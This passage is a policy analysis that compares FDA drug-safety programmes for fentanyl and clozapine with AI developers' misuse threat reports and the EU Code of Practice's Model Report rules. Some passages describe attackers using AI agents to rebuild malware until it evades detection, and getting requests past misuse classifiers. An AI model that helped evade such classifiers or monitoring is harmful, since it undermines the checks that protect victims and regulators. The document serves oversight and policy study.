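| December 2013 | 14% of surveyed prescribers thought non-tolerant patients could take TIRF products | August 2014: track doctors who prescribe to these patients |
| December 2014 | 15% of surveyed prescribers thought so | August 2015: analyse prescription records |
| December 2015 | 51% of patients were not tolerant | November 2016: repeat the analysis in more detail, for each product |
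| December 2016, with a later supplement | 35% to 55% were not tolerant, depending on the product | December 2017: check the method used to measure tolerance |

The programme had become weaker in one respect. Doctors originally signed a form stating "My patient is opioid tolerant". The companies and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement, so in 2013 the FDA allowed doctors to state only that they understood what tolerance meant.

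In December 2017, FDA reviewers concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives" (Cerny and Harris, 2017, *Review of the sixth Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Report*). They found that it had failed to restrict TIRF products to appropriate patients and had only partly met its aim of educating people about the risks. They could not tell whether it was preventing accidental exposure, for example among children, or unsafe switching between products.

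### How strong was the evidence?

The companies had reasonable objections to the prescription data. Patients take TIRF products only when they need them, so they might not use a prescription for weeks after collecting it. The database the companies used also covered only 86% of retail pharmacy prescriptions, so it could have missed some patients' other opioids. The FDA's reviewers accepted that some patients might be tolerant even if the records didn't show it. But even if the companies had misclassified half of the 12,916 patients, a quarter of all patients would still have received a drug that was unsafe for them at any dose.

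Some evidence also suggests that the programme helped. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, studied prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Before the programme, an average of 30% of first TIRF prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by about a fifth when the programme began, and then by about 2% a month. Auth was a manager in the FDA division that reviewed the REMS.

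The Medicare study's starting figure is lower than the companies' 51% partly because it used a looser test. It counted patients as tolerant if their average opioid dose was high enough over any of several periods, from the previous week to the previous 90 days. Both studies could be right that many patients were not tolerant, and the Medicare study suggests that more patients would have been non-tolerant without the programme.

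Total TIRF prescriptions fell by 27% when the programme began, but started to rise about a year later and nearly returned to their earlier level. The initial fall was about the same for patients with and without cancer, so the programme may have kept the drugs from some of the cancer patients they were meant for. Over the whole period, 72% of prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year.

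The rebound coincided with growing use of Subsys, a fentanyl spray made by Insys Therapeutics. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that Insys used aggressive and possibly illegal sales tactics and helped doctors and patients through the REMS requirements. US prosecutors charged Insys's founder with racketeering in 2017.

### The stronger fentanyl rules

The FDA took the programme to two advisory committees in August 2018. The companies proposed several changes, including a patient registry and a form on which doctors would again attest to tolerance, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. In March 2019, a month after Rollman and colleagues published their study, the FDA announced that it would require stronger safeguards (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*).

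The FDA approved the new rules in December 2020. Doctors had to document tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacists had to verify it before dispensing (FDA, *Questions and Answers*). Doctors also had to enrol outpatients in a registry and report any overdose, addiction or abuse. The rules took full effect on 29 March 2021 (FDA, *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021*).

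The recurring reports led to stronger safeguards, and the FDA cited them as a reason for the change. But more than five years passed between the report that half of patients were not tolerant and the rule that pharmacists must check for tolerance. It is hard to know how much longer the FDA would have taken without the committees and the published study. Its reviewers had found the programme inadequate before either, but kept asking for more analysis.

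The new rules had little time to work. US sales of TIRF products had already fallen by more than half between 2015 and 2017, and the manufacturers ended production in September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them. The FDA says it did not ask the manufacturers to stop.

### Clozapine and its blood tests

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other treatments have failed to control. In a trial of such patients, 30% responded to clozapine and 4% to an older drug, according to Farchione (2024), in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products*, a set of FDA presentations. Clozapine also reduces suicidal behaviour, but it can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. In a 1977 Finnish study of patients who had no regular blood tests, 7 of the 16 who developed the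 condition died.

When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it required weekly blood tests. It later relaxed the schedule to weekly tests for six months, fortnightly tests for the next six and monthly tests after that. Each company kept its own patient registry until September 2015, when a shared REMS replaced these registries. About 50,000 prescribers and 28,000 pharmacies had to be certified, and the pharmacy had to confirm for every prescription that the patient had a recent, acceptable blood count.

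Within weeks, technical faults disrupted patients' access to the drug. In November 2015 the FDA let pharmacies dispense without the checks. The following year the companies estimated that 52% of patients would not receive clozapine if the system required a current test result. Some of those patients had probably been tested, but their doctors had not entered the results.

The FDA phased in most of the requirements by 2019. In 2021 the companies changed the firm that ran the programme, and everyone had to enrol again. Callers to the help line waited a long time, and some patients could not get their medicine, so the FDA again stopped enforcing the rules.

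| Requirement | November 2015 | May 2016 | February 2019 | November 2021 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient enrolled | Not enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Acceptable blood count, or doctor's reason for continuing, on file | Not enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Prescriber and pharmacy certified | Not enforced | Not enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
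| Blood count up to date | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced |

In a correction to its briefing papers, FDA (2024) reported that 64,208 patients had received clozapine through exceptions that let pharmacists dispense it when some conditions were not met. Even so, only 148,000 people filled an outpatient prescription in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million Americans had schizophrenia that other drugs did not control. The REMS was only one reason for this gap, since clozapine has other serious side effects and the blood tests are themselves a burden.

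### Did clozapine still need the programme?

In 2023 the FDA began to re-evaluate the clozapine REMS. The companies' reports were inconclusive, partly because the programme had never fully operated, so the FDA used insurance claims, medical records and a study of 6,488 new clozapine users in the military veterans' health system.

Severe neutropenia was still a danger. Among the veterans, 0.4% developed it within a year, and about a fifth of all cases occurred after more than two years of treatment. Across the studies of patients who were tested regularly, at most 6% of those with severe neutropenia died, compared with 35% to 44% in the data on patients who were not tested regularly.

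These figures give a rough idea of what testing achieves. The FDA put the risk without monitoring at 2.6 cases per 100 patient-years in the first six months, which would mean about 13 cases and five or six deaths among 1,000 new patients. The highest estimate with monitoring was 1.3% over a full year, which would mean 13 cases but fewer than one death among the same number of patients. The case for testing is strong, although we can't attribute the whole difference to it, because the estimate without monitoring rests on very few cases and hospitals have become better at treating infections since 1977.

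The case for making pharmacies check the tests was much weaker. Patients in the insurance data typically had about two tests a month during the first six months, when they should have had about four, and roughly 20% had none, so many doctors were neglecting the schedule while the programme existed. Others followed it closely even without full enforcement, as about 70% of the veterans had at least 21 tests in the same period. Because the FDA had never enforced all the rules, nobody could say how much testing the REMS had caused.

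The FDA considered keeping part of the programme. But to ensure that only trained doctors prescribed clozapine, it would also have had to keep certifying pharmacies and have them check each doctor's status. Even a programme limited to education would therefore have restricted where patients could get the drug.

On 19 November 2024, outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not require pharmacies to verify blood counts through the REMS, and by the same margin against compulsory education. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), most advisers expected doctors to keep testing. Some thought a few patients would miss tests, but considered this better than leaving severe schizophrenia untreated. The one member who voted for verification saw a role for it in the first 18 weeks of treatment, when the risk is highest.

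Doctors who prescribed clozapine viewed their programme more favourably. In the national survey described in *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (2025), two-thirds of respondents said the programme's positive features outweighed the negative ones. However, a survey of prescribers leaves out doctors whom the paperwork deterred from prescribing clozapine at all.

The FDA stopped expecting anyone to participate in the clozapine REMS on 24 February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June. It kept the warning on the label and still recommends the same schedule of blood tests (FDA, 2025). A regulator can therefore withdraw a burdensome safeguard while still acknowledging the risk. But this withdrawal came nearly nine years after the companies estimated that full enforcement would deny clozapine to half of patients.

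The early evidence on access is ambiguous. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New clozapine prescriptions rose from a monthly average of 9.9 per 10,000 patients before March 2025 to 15.0 afterwards, but the average number of new users fell from 154 a month to 140. The rate rose because the number of patients in the database who could have started clozapine fell faster, so the increase may partly reflect changes in the records. The study did not examine whether patients were still having blood tests or how many developed neutropenia, so it does not show whether removing the REMS was safe.

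### Measurement, decision and enforcement

The two programmes failed at different points, and better reports would have fixed only some of the problems.

The fentanyl companies and the FDA agreed to treat 65% correct answers as adequate understanding of a safety message. The FDA set no numerical target for reducing harm, so the programme could meet its knowledge target while half of patients lacked opioid tolerance. After 2021, the clozapine companies could not even confirm reports of severe neutropenia, the harm their programme was meant to prevent. For both drugs, the most useful evidence came from prescription and medical records kept independently of the REMS.

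By late 2016 the FDA knew that about half of TIRF patients appeared not to be opioid-tolerant. Checking the method behind that estimate was sensible, but the programme was failing whether the true share was 35% or 55%. The FDA could have required pharmacists to verify tolerance while the companies refined the estimate. A rule set in advance, such as a mandatory review if more than 10% of patients were not tolerant, would have made the delay in acting harder to justify. For clozapine, the FDA repeatedly adjusted or suspended the rules before it began asking in 2023 whether patients still needed them.

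**Enforcement.** The fentanyl companies were responsible for disciplining the doctors who prescribed their products, which gave them a commercial reason not to investigate closely. By 2018 they had confirmed 471 violations, most commonly late forms and prescriptions dispensed without authorisation, and had removed 11 prescribers. The reports that Rollman and colleagues obtained did not record any doctor being removed for prescribing to a non-tolerant patient. The companies relied largely on complaints, audits and routine programme data, which were unlikely to expose such prescribing.

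The clozapine programme enforced its rules mainly by withholding the drug. If a doctor failed to send in a form, the patient could lose the only approved treatment for their illness.

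## The threat reports AI developers publish now

AI developers publish some of what they know about misuse in documents usually called threat reports. These reports are voluntary, although some laws now require developers to report on risk. Each developer decides when to publish and which cases to describe, and no regulator has to assess the reports.

### OpenAI's series

OpenAI has published threat reports since 2024. From *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) to the February 2026 issue, each report covered many kinds of misuse. The June 2025 report, for example, described ten cases, including scams, fake job schemes and covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Since *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, each issue has covered only one or two operations. The most recent is *Disrupting AI-enabled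 “false front” operations*, from October.

| Published | Time since the previous issue | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | First issue shown | Several kinds, including a romance scam from Cambodia |
| 5 June 2025 | 15 weeks | Ten, of which four probably originated in China |
| October 2025 | About 4 months | Several kinds, including scams from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria |
| 25 February 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Seven: four influence operations, two scams and one attempt to approach US officials and analysts |
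| 10 June 2026 | 15 weeks | Two influence operations, probably Chinese |
| 31 July 2026 | 7 weeks | One scam network in Cambodia |
| 25 August 2026 | Under 4 weeks | One Russian influence operation |
| 8 October 2026 | 6 weeks | Two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian |

OpenAI publishes its threat reports at irregular intervals, which can confuse specialists. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2025) called the June 2025 issue its "annual report", although the previous issue had appeared 15 weeks earlier.

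The mix of cases has also changed. The six since June 2026 are all influence operations or scams. Readers of the series can't tell whether hackers stopped using ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped catching them, or OpenAI chose to write about other cases.

Most case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describe the actor, their behaviour, what the model produced for them and the impact. Investigators also explain how they traced an operation to a country. In one case, the users claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during mainland office hours. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), one clue was that a supposedly Israeli think tank's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic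 light.

OpenAI nearly always reports banning the accounts, and it often reports sharing information with authorities or other companies. It also receives information from other companies. The investigation behind the July report began with leads from WhatsApp, according to KOCPC's *Cambodian scam syndicates used ChatGPT to forge passports and manage debt ledgers* (2026).

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a standard measure of impact that runs from 1 to 6 based on how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It put the fake think tank at the lower end of Category 3. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating in October. The Russian operators said they had sent schools in Lima a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine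 that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI warned that the same operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes longer reports less often. It issued three in 2025, in March, August and November. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable and novel ones.

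Anthropic's separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 is less selective. Of these accounts, 67.3% (about 560) had used AI to write malware or other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic has also published recurring counts of banned accounts and appeals on its Transparency Hub, separately from its threat reports.

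Google comes closest to a regular timetable. Its Threat Intelligence Group published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) in November 2025, and Google has since issued four more trackers at intervals of 10 to 17 weeks, the latest on 16 November 2026. CyberInsider lists the sources for the September issue as Google's tracking of attackers, its platform defences and investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Victims call Mandiant in after an attack, so Google can learn about consequences that a developer would not see in its own logs. But the trackers also cover other companies' AI tools, so a count of their cases would not measure misuse of Google's Gemini models. Google responds to misuse in a similar way to OpenAI and Anthropic. In September it reported disabling accounts and using the cases to improve its safeguards, according to SecurityBrief.

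### One case in a drug signal table

The "Date Bait" case in OpenAI's February 2026 threat report shows how much of a drug company's signal table such a report could fill.

Scammers, very likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service. The advertisements targeted Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to the messaging app Telegram, where people and software persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment.

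| Field | What OpenAI reported | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal term | A semi-automated romance and task scam | Yes |
| Date detected | Nothing | No |
| Status | Accounts banned; nothing on whether the scammers returned | Partly |
| Date closed | Nothing | No |
| Source | The scammers' own prompts; nothing on what first drew attention to them | Partly |
| Reason for evaluation and key data | Probably hundreds of victims a month, and perhaps thousands of dollars a day | Yes |
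| Method of evaluation | Analysis of the scammers' prompts and comparison with public reporting; OpenAI could not verify the scammers' figures | Partly |
| Action taken or planned | A ban on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one business customer | Yes |

The missing detection date matters most. If OpenAI had given both that date and the date of the scammers' first prompt, readers could work out how long the scam ran before anyone noticed. At hundreds of victims a month, detecting the scam after six months instead of one could mean more than a thousand extra victims.

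The comparison is a little unfair, because Date Bait is a single case, like a well-documented report about one patient, and a drug signal usually concerns a pattern. A signal might be that scammers increasingly let software talk to their victims. OpenAI has some of the material to evaluate this. It has disrupted several romance scams and described the steps they share, which are to attract the target, stir up emotion, and then take the money. With a date and a rough size for each scam, OpenAI could start to show whether automation was spreading. It considers its evidence too fragmentary to compare scams reliably, but it could say so in a signal table and leave the signal open.

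### The series compared with periodic drug reports

Some features of a periodic drug report have a rough equivalent in the threat reports.

| Feature | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Google's roughly quarterly trackers |
| A defined reporting period | Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Stable categories | Anthropic's seven areas, if it keeps them |
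| Exposure | None in the case studies described here |
| Cumulative totals | OpenAI's count of 30 covert influence operations exposed in two and a half years |
| Closed or refuted signals | OpenAI's follow-ups on earlier operations; Anthropic's finding of no malicious cyber activity on two groups of models |
| Tests of safeguards | Occasional evidence of what an actor did after a refusal or a ban |

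Even the reporting period is unclear. Anthropic gives the same start and end dates for its whole report and for the cyber cases, but calls the first period "the past eight months" and the second "the past six months". A drug assessor would probably ask which length is correct, because a rate of misuse depends on it.

The lack of exposure figures is a bigger problem. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says its safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The finding could be good evidence that the safeguards work, or it could mean few people had used the models. Suppose Anthropic normally catches one attack per 100,000 conversations. In ten million conversations, it would expect to catch 100 attacks, so finding none would be striking. In 50,000 conversations, it would have about a 61% chance of finding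 none even if the safeguards did nothing.

OpenAI sometimes follows up on an operation it has already exposed. When it returned to Stop News, a Russian operation, it found that the operators had carried on after being exposed and were making more short videos. Their mix of propaganda and ordinary advertising still suggested a company running influence campaigns for hire, as OpenAI had reported the year before. Of everything in the series, this follow-up is closest to a drug company's update on an open safety signal.

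In a case from February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. If OpenAI had counted only refusals, it would have recorded a success. But the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, and OpenAI learned from this request that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model.

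Anthropic reports more changes to its safeguards than OpenAI does, but it's hard to tell how well the changes work. After the 832-account analysis, it updated the classifiers that detect its highest-risk users. After banning a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, it added monitoring for related activity, but its case study gives no results. A test of the monitoring might compare how quickly Anthropic banned similar attackers before and after adding it.

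### Do attackers gain efficiency or new abilities?

Developers have often argued that AI helps people do familiar kinds of harm more efficiently, without giving them new abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found "no significant audience increase due to our services". IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that, in October 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that attackers were using its models to develop novel offensive capabilities. OpenAI said the attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working.

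The best evidence for this view concerns influence operations. In February 2026, OpenAI compared AI-generated posts that a Russian-linked network had created in the same batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some accounts were much more popular than others. This suggests that AI-written text does not attract an audience by itself. The comparison does not show that the network could have produced as many posts without AI.

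OpenAI still made a version of the argument in October 2026, when it wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". But the Iranian operators had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. That is arguably a new ability for someone who couldn't write such articles before.

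For cyberattacks, the argument has become much harder to defend. Google wrote in November 2025 that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains", though in February 2026 it again emphasised productivity gains. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. By September, one criminal had used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider.

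Anthropic went further in September 2026, concluding that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. Two of its cases support this:

- **A lone hacktivist:** a French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software for running websites, and broke into at least four sites. The same person took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.
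- **A group that included students:** Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, set AI agents to search for flaws in network equipment. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

The students were not beginners, since one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic also defines the "uplift" from AI as how much more harm people caused with it than they would have caused without it, and no case study can show what would have happened without it. Anthropic relies instead on its investigators' judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, which seems plausible. But because Anthropic picked its most novel cases, they are better evidence of what one person can now do than of how many people are doing it.

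The distinction between efficiency and ability also no longer holds at this scale. A small group that finds a dozen of those flaws in a month can attack organisations that would previously have been beyond its reach, even though a skilled person could in principle find each flaw by hand. The claim about efficiency still seems accurate for most of the influence operations OpenAI has published, but it no longer describes the most serious cyber cases.

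The publishers also have something to gain from what they report. OpenAI benefits if people believe its models add little to the harm. Google sells security products, and it announced its November tracker in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes Google's AI defences.

### The case for the present form

Voluntary reports can be quick. OpenAI published four between June and October 2026, in less time than a single yearly drug report can take to go through the EU procedure. A developer can also ban an account before writing a report. But publication is sometimes slow. Anthropic's September report includes activity the company disrupted as early as December 2025. It also describes Russian hackers who redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to malware, a method Microsoft had described in July. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities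 and industry partners where appropriate, so some defenders may have learned of the activity before the report came out.

Many of Anthropic's cyber cases also give defenders indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses an attacker used, which a company can look for in its own records. A hotel with a list of these addresses might find out in minutes whether hackers have tampered with its Wi-Fi. A table of totals like those in a periodic drug report would not help with this.

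Developers also have good reasons to withhold some information. The Russian hackers in the hotel case had AI agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. If Anthropic published exactly how its classifiers recognise misuse, attackers could use the same method to evade them. OpenAI's investigators have already seen people remove well-known signs of AI writing from their text, according to IT Brew. To protect victims, OpenAI redacts their identities and Anthropic leaves many of the affected companies unnamed.

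These are reasons to keep some details from the public, but a developer could still give those details to a regulator in confidence. A developer that is free to withhold details can also leave out embarrassing facts, such as how long it took to notice a scam.

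## Recurring risk reports under the EU Code of Practice, US state laws and company policies

AI developers already have to produce some recurring reports on risk, but none deals only with misuse. The closest equivalent to a periodic drug safety report is the Model Report, which developers of the most advanced models submit to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them under the EU's AI Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the rules for this report. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act applies to them whether or not they sign.

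The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, along with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model. The first three can result from misuse. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A romance scam like Date Bait probably does not qualify, because much older models can write flirtatious text messages. A developer could therefore write a complete Model Report without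 mentioning a kind of fraud that appears repeatedly in OpenAI's threat reports.

### Monitoring a model after release

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a signatory monitors its model from release until retirement. The signatory uses the findings to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether to update the Model Report.

The measure lists eleven methods as examples. A company could collect information about users who break its rules and the incidents that follow. It could search known malware, code repositories and public forums for signs of how people use the model, or analyse logs while protecting users' privacy. Companies must take these examples into account but don't have to adopt them all. A company that builds its own products on the model must monitor the model inside those products, so OpenAI can't limit its monitoring to the version it sells to other businesses.

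Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. It can skip these arrangements if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed.

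In this respect the Code goes further than the EU's periodic procedure for drugs, where assessors work mainly from the company's own data. But outside evaluators can test only a model's capabilities. They might discover that it can find flaws in network equipment, but only someone with access to the developer's logs could see that a group of students had spent the past month using it for that.

### Stating in advance what would change the decision

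A signatory submits its first Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, its expected uses, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it adopted. It also compares the model's risks when those safeguards are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the AI Office can check how the company interpreted its test results.

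Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

For example, a developer might release a model that can find serious software flaws, on the grounds that its classifiers stop 99% of attackers' requests. It could state that this justification fails if they stop less than 95%. If testers then found a trick that got one in five requests past the classifiers, the developer would have to reassess the model. It could not just ask for more analysis, as the FDA did for years over fast-acting fentanyl.

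However, the Code does not require the conditions to be numerical, so a developer could write that its justification would fail if "attackers' methods improve substantially" and then take a long time to decide whether they had.

### What triggers an update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples:

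- One of the conditions that the company described in advance has come about.
- The model has changed, perhaps through further training or access to new tools.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

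A "similar" model can belong to another company. If criminals used one developer's model to shut down a hospital network, a competitor with an equally capable model might have to reconsider its own report, even if it had seen no such attack. EMA similarly requires every company that sells a substance to adopt the same warning, including those with no reported cases.

The company must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. If it is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving an update, and may redact only what national security law requires.

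These triggers depend on the company's own judgement. The company has to notice a change in how people misuse the model, connect that change to its earlier justification, and decide that the change materially weakens that justification. A fixed timetable is valuable partly because it removes some of this discretion.

### The six-monthly update and its exceptions

The Code does have a timetable for a signatory's most capable models. The company must give the AI Office an updated report on each of them at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

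- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting, such as its access to tools, have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, an already assessed model for every systemic risk.

The exception for unchanged models is the sharpest difference from drug reporting. Semaglutide is the same molecule it was in 2017, yet Novo Nordisk still has to report on it because doctors keep learning about its effects, such as the link with NAION. The misuse of an AI model can likewise change while the model stays the same. For example, a criminal might publish instructions for reliably using it to attack water companies, and thousands of people might copy them. A company relying on the exception would then have to provide an update only if it recognised this as one of the triggers.

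Frequent releases could also weaken the timetable. A developer that launches a better model every five months would submit a new Model Report each time, but its older models might no longer rank among its most capable, so no six-monthly updates would be due even if people kept misusing them for years. The Code partly compensates by having companies consider monitoring data from similar models when they identify a new model's risks. The new report should therefore include lessons from the old model, though the company does not have to present them as a history of misuse.

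When an update is due, the company must repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse parts that are still appropriate. It must also add a changelog, with a version number and date, that explains how and why the report has changed. The changelog lets the AI Office find the new material quickly.

### From a finding to a safeguard

Under Measure 4.2, a company that determines a model's risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, must take appropriate measures before proceeding. It can restrict access to the model, withdraw it, recall it or decide not to release it. It must also adopt safeguards and assess the risks again. The developer in the classifier example might restrict the model's hacking abilities to vetted security firms, repair the classifiers, and reopen access after new tests.

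The company makes this decision using criteria it writes itself. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model's capabilities. A drug company, by contrast, proposes safeguards, and regulators decide whether they are enough.

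The Code tries to limit conflicts of interest inside the company. In the arrangement it presumes to be sufficient, executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their work creates, and a different executive with no responsibility for that work monitors those risks. A board committee or independent body oversees the process, and someone else provides assurance that it is adequate. These roles seem hard to interpret, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for assigning them.

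The table compares the result with a periodic drug report in the EU.

| Feature | Periodic drug report | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Every six months at first, then less often | Before release, after certain events, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Product unchanged | Report still due | No six-monthly update required |
| Amount of use | An estimate of exposure and the method behind it | A description of how people have used the model, with no required figures |
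| Signals | A table of those opened, closed or still under evaluation | No table required |
| What is new | Interval and cumulative data | A changelog |
| Regulator's assessment | PRAC's recommendation by day 120, with four possible outcomes | No deadline or fixed set of outcomes in the Code |

The missing exposure figures matter most for misuse. The Code recognises the number of users as a source of systemic risk, but a developer can describe its users as "businesses and consumers worldwide" without saying how many it has. Without that number, the AI Office cannot calculate a rate of misuse. It can request the number, but it would have to ask each company separately, and two developers might count users differently.

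### Who has signed, and what the public can read

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 do not make models that that chapter covers. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

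Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate their compliance by other means. They have to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they have not committed to the Code's six-monthly updates or its changelog. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

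The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories must publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a signatory that considers publication unnecessary could publish nothing and still follow the Code. A published summary should include a high-level account of the risk assessment and safeguards, but signatories can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

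OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the safety framework it gives the AI Office. It explains how OpenAI assesses its models in general, whereas a Model Report contains the findings for a particular model. Some findings appear in the system cards that OpenAI publishes with major releases, according to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). However, system cards come out at launch, before most users have had a chance to misuse the model.

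### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require safeguards. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

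*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, 3% would be €1.5 billion. The limit for a continuing REMS violation is $10 million.

These powers resemble a drug regulator's, but the procedure is much less predictable. The AI Office says its first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient. The dialogues may fix a problem faster than a formal order, but they have no deadline like PRAC's day 120, when the regulator must reach a conclusion even if the company's explanation is incomplete.

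The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

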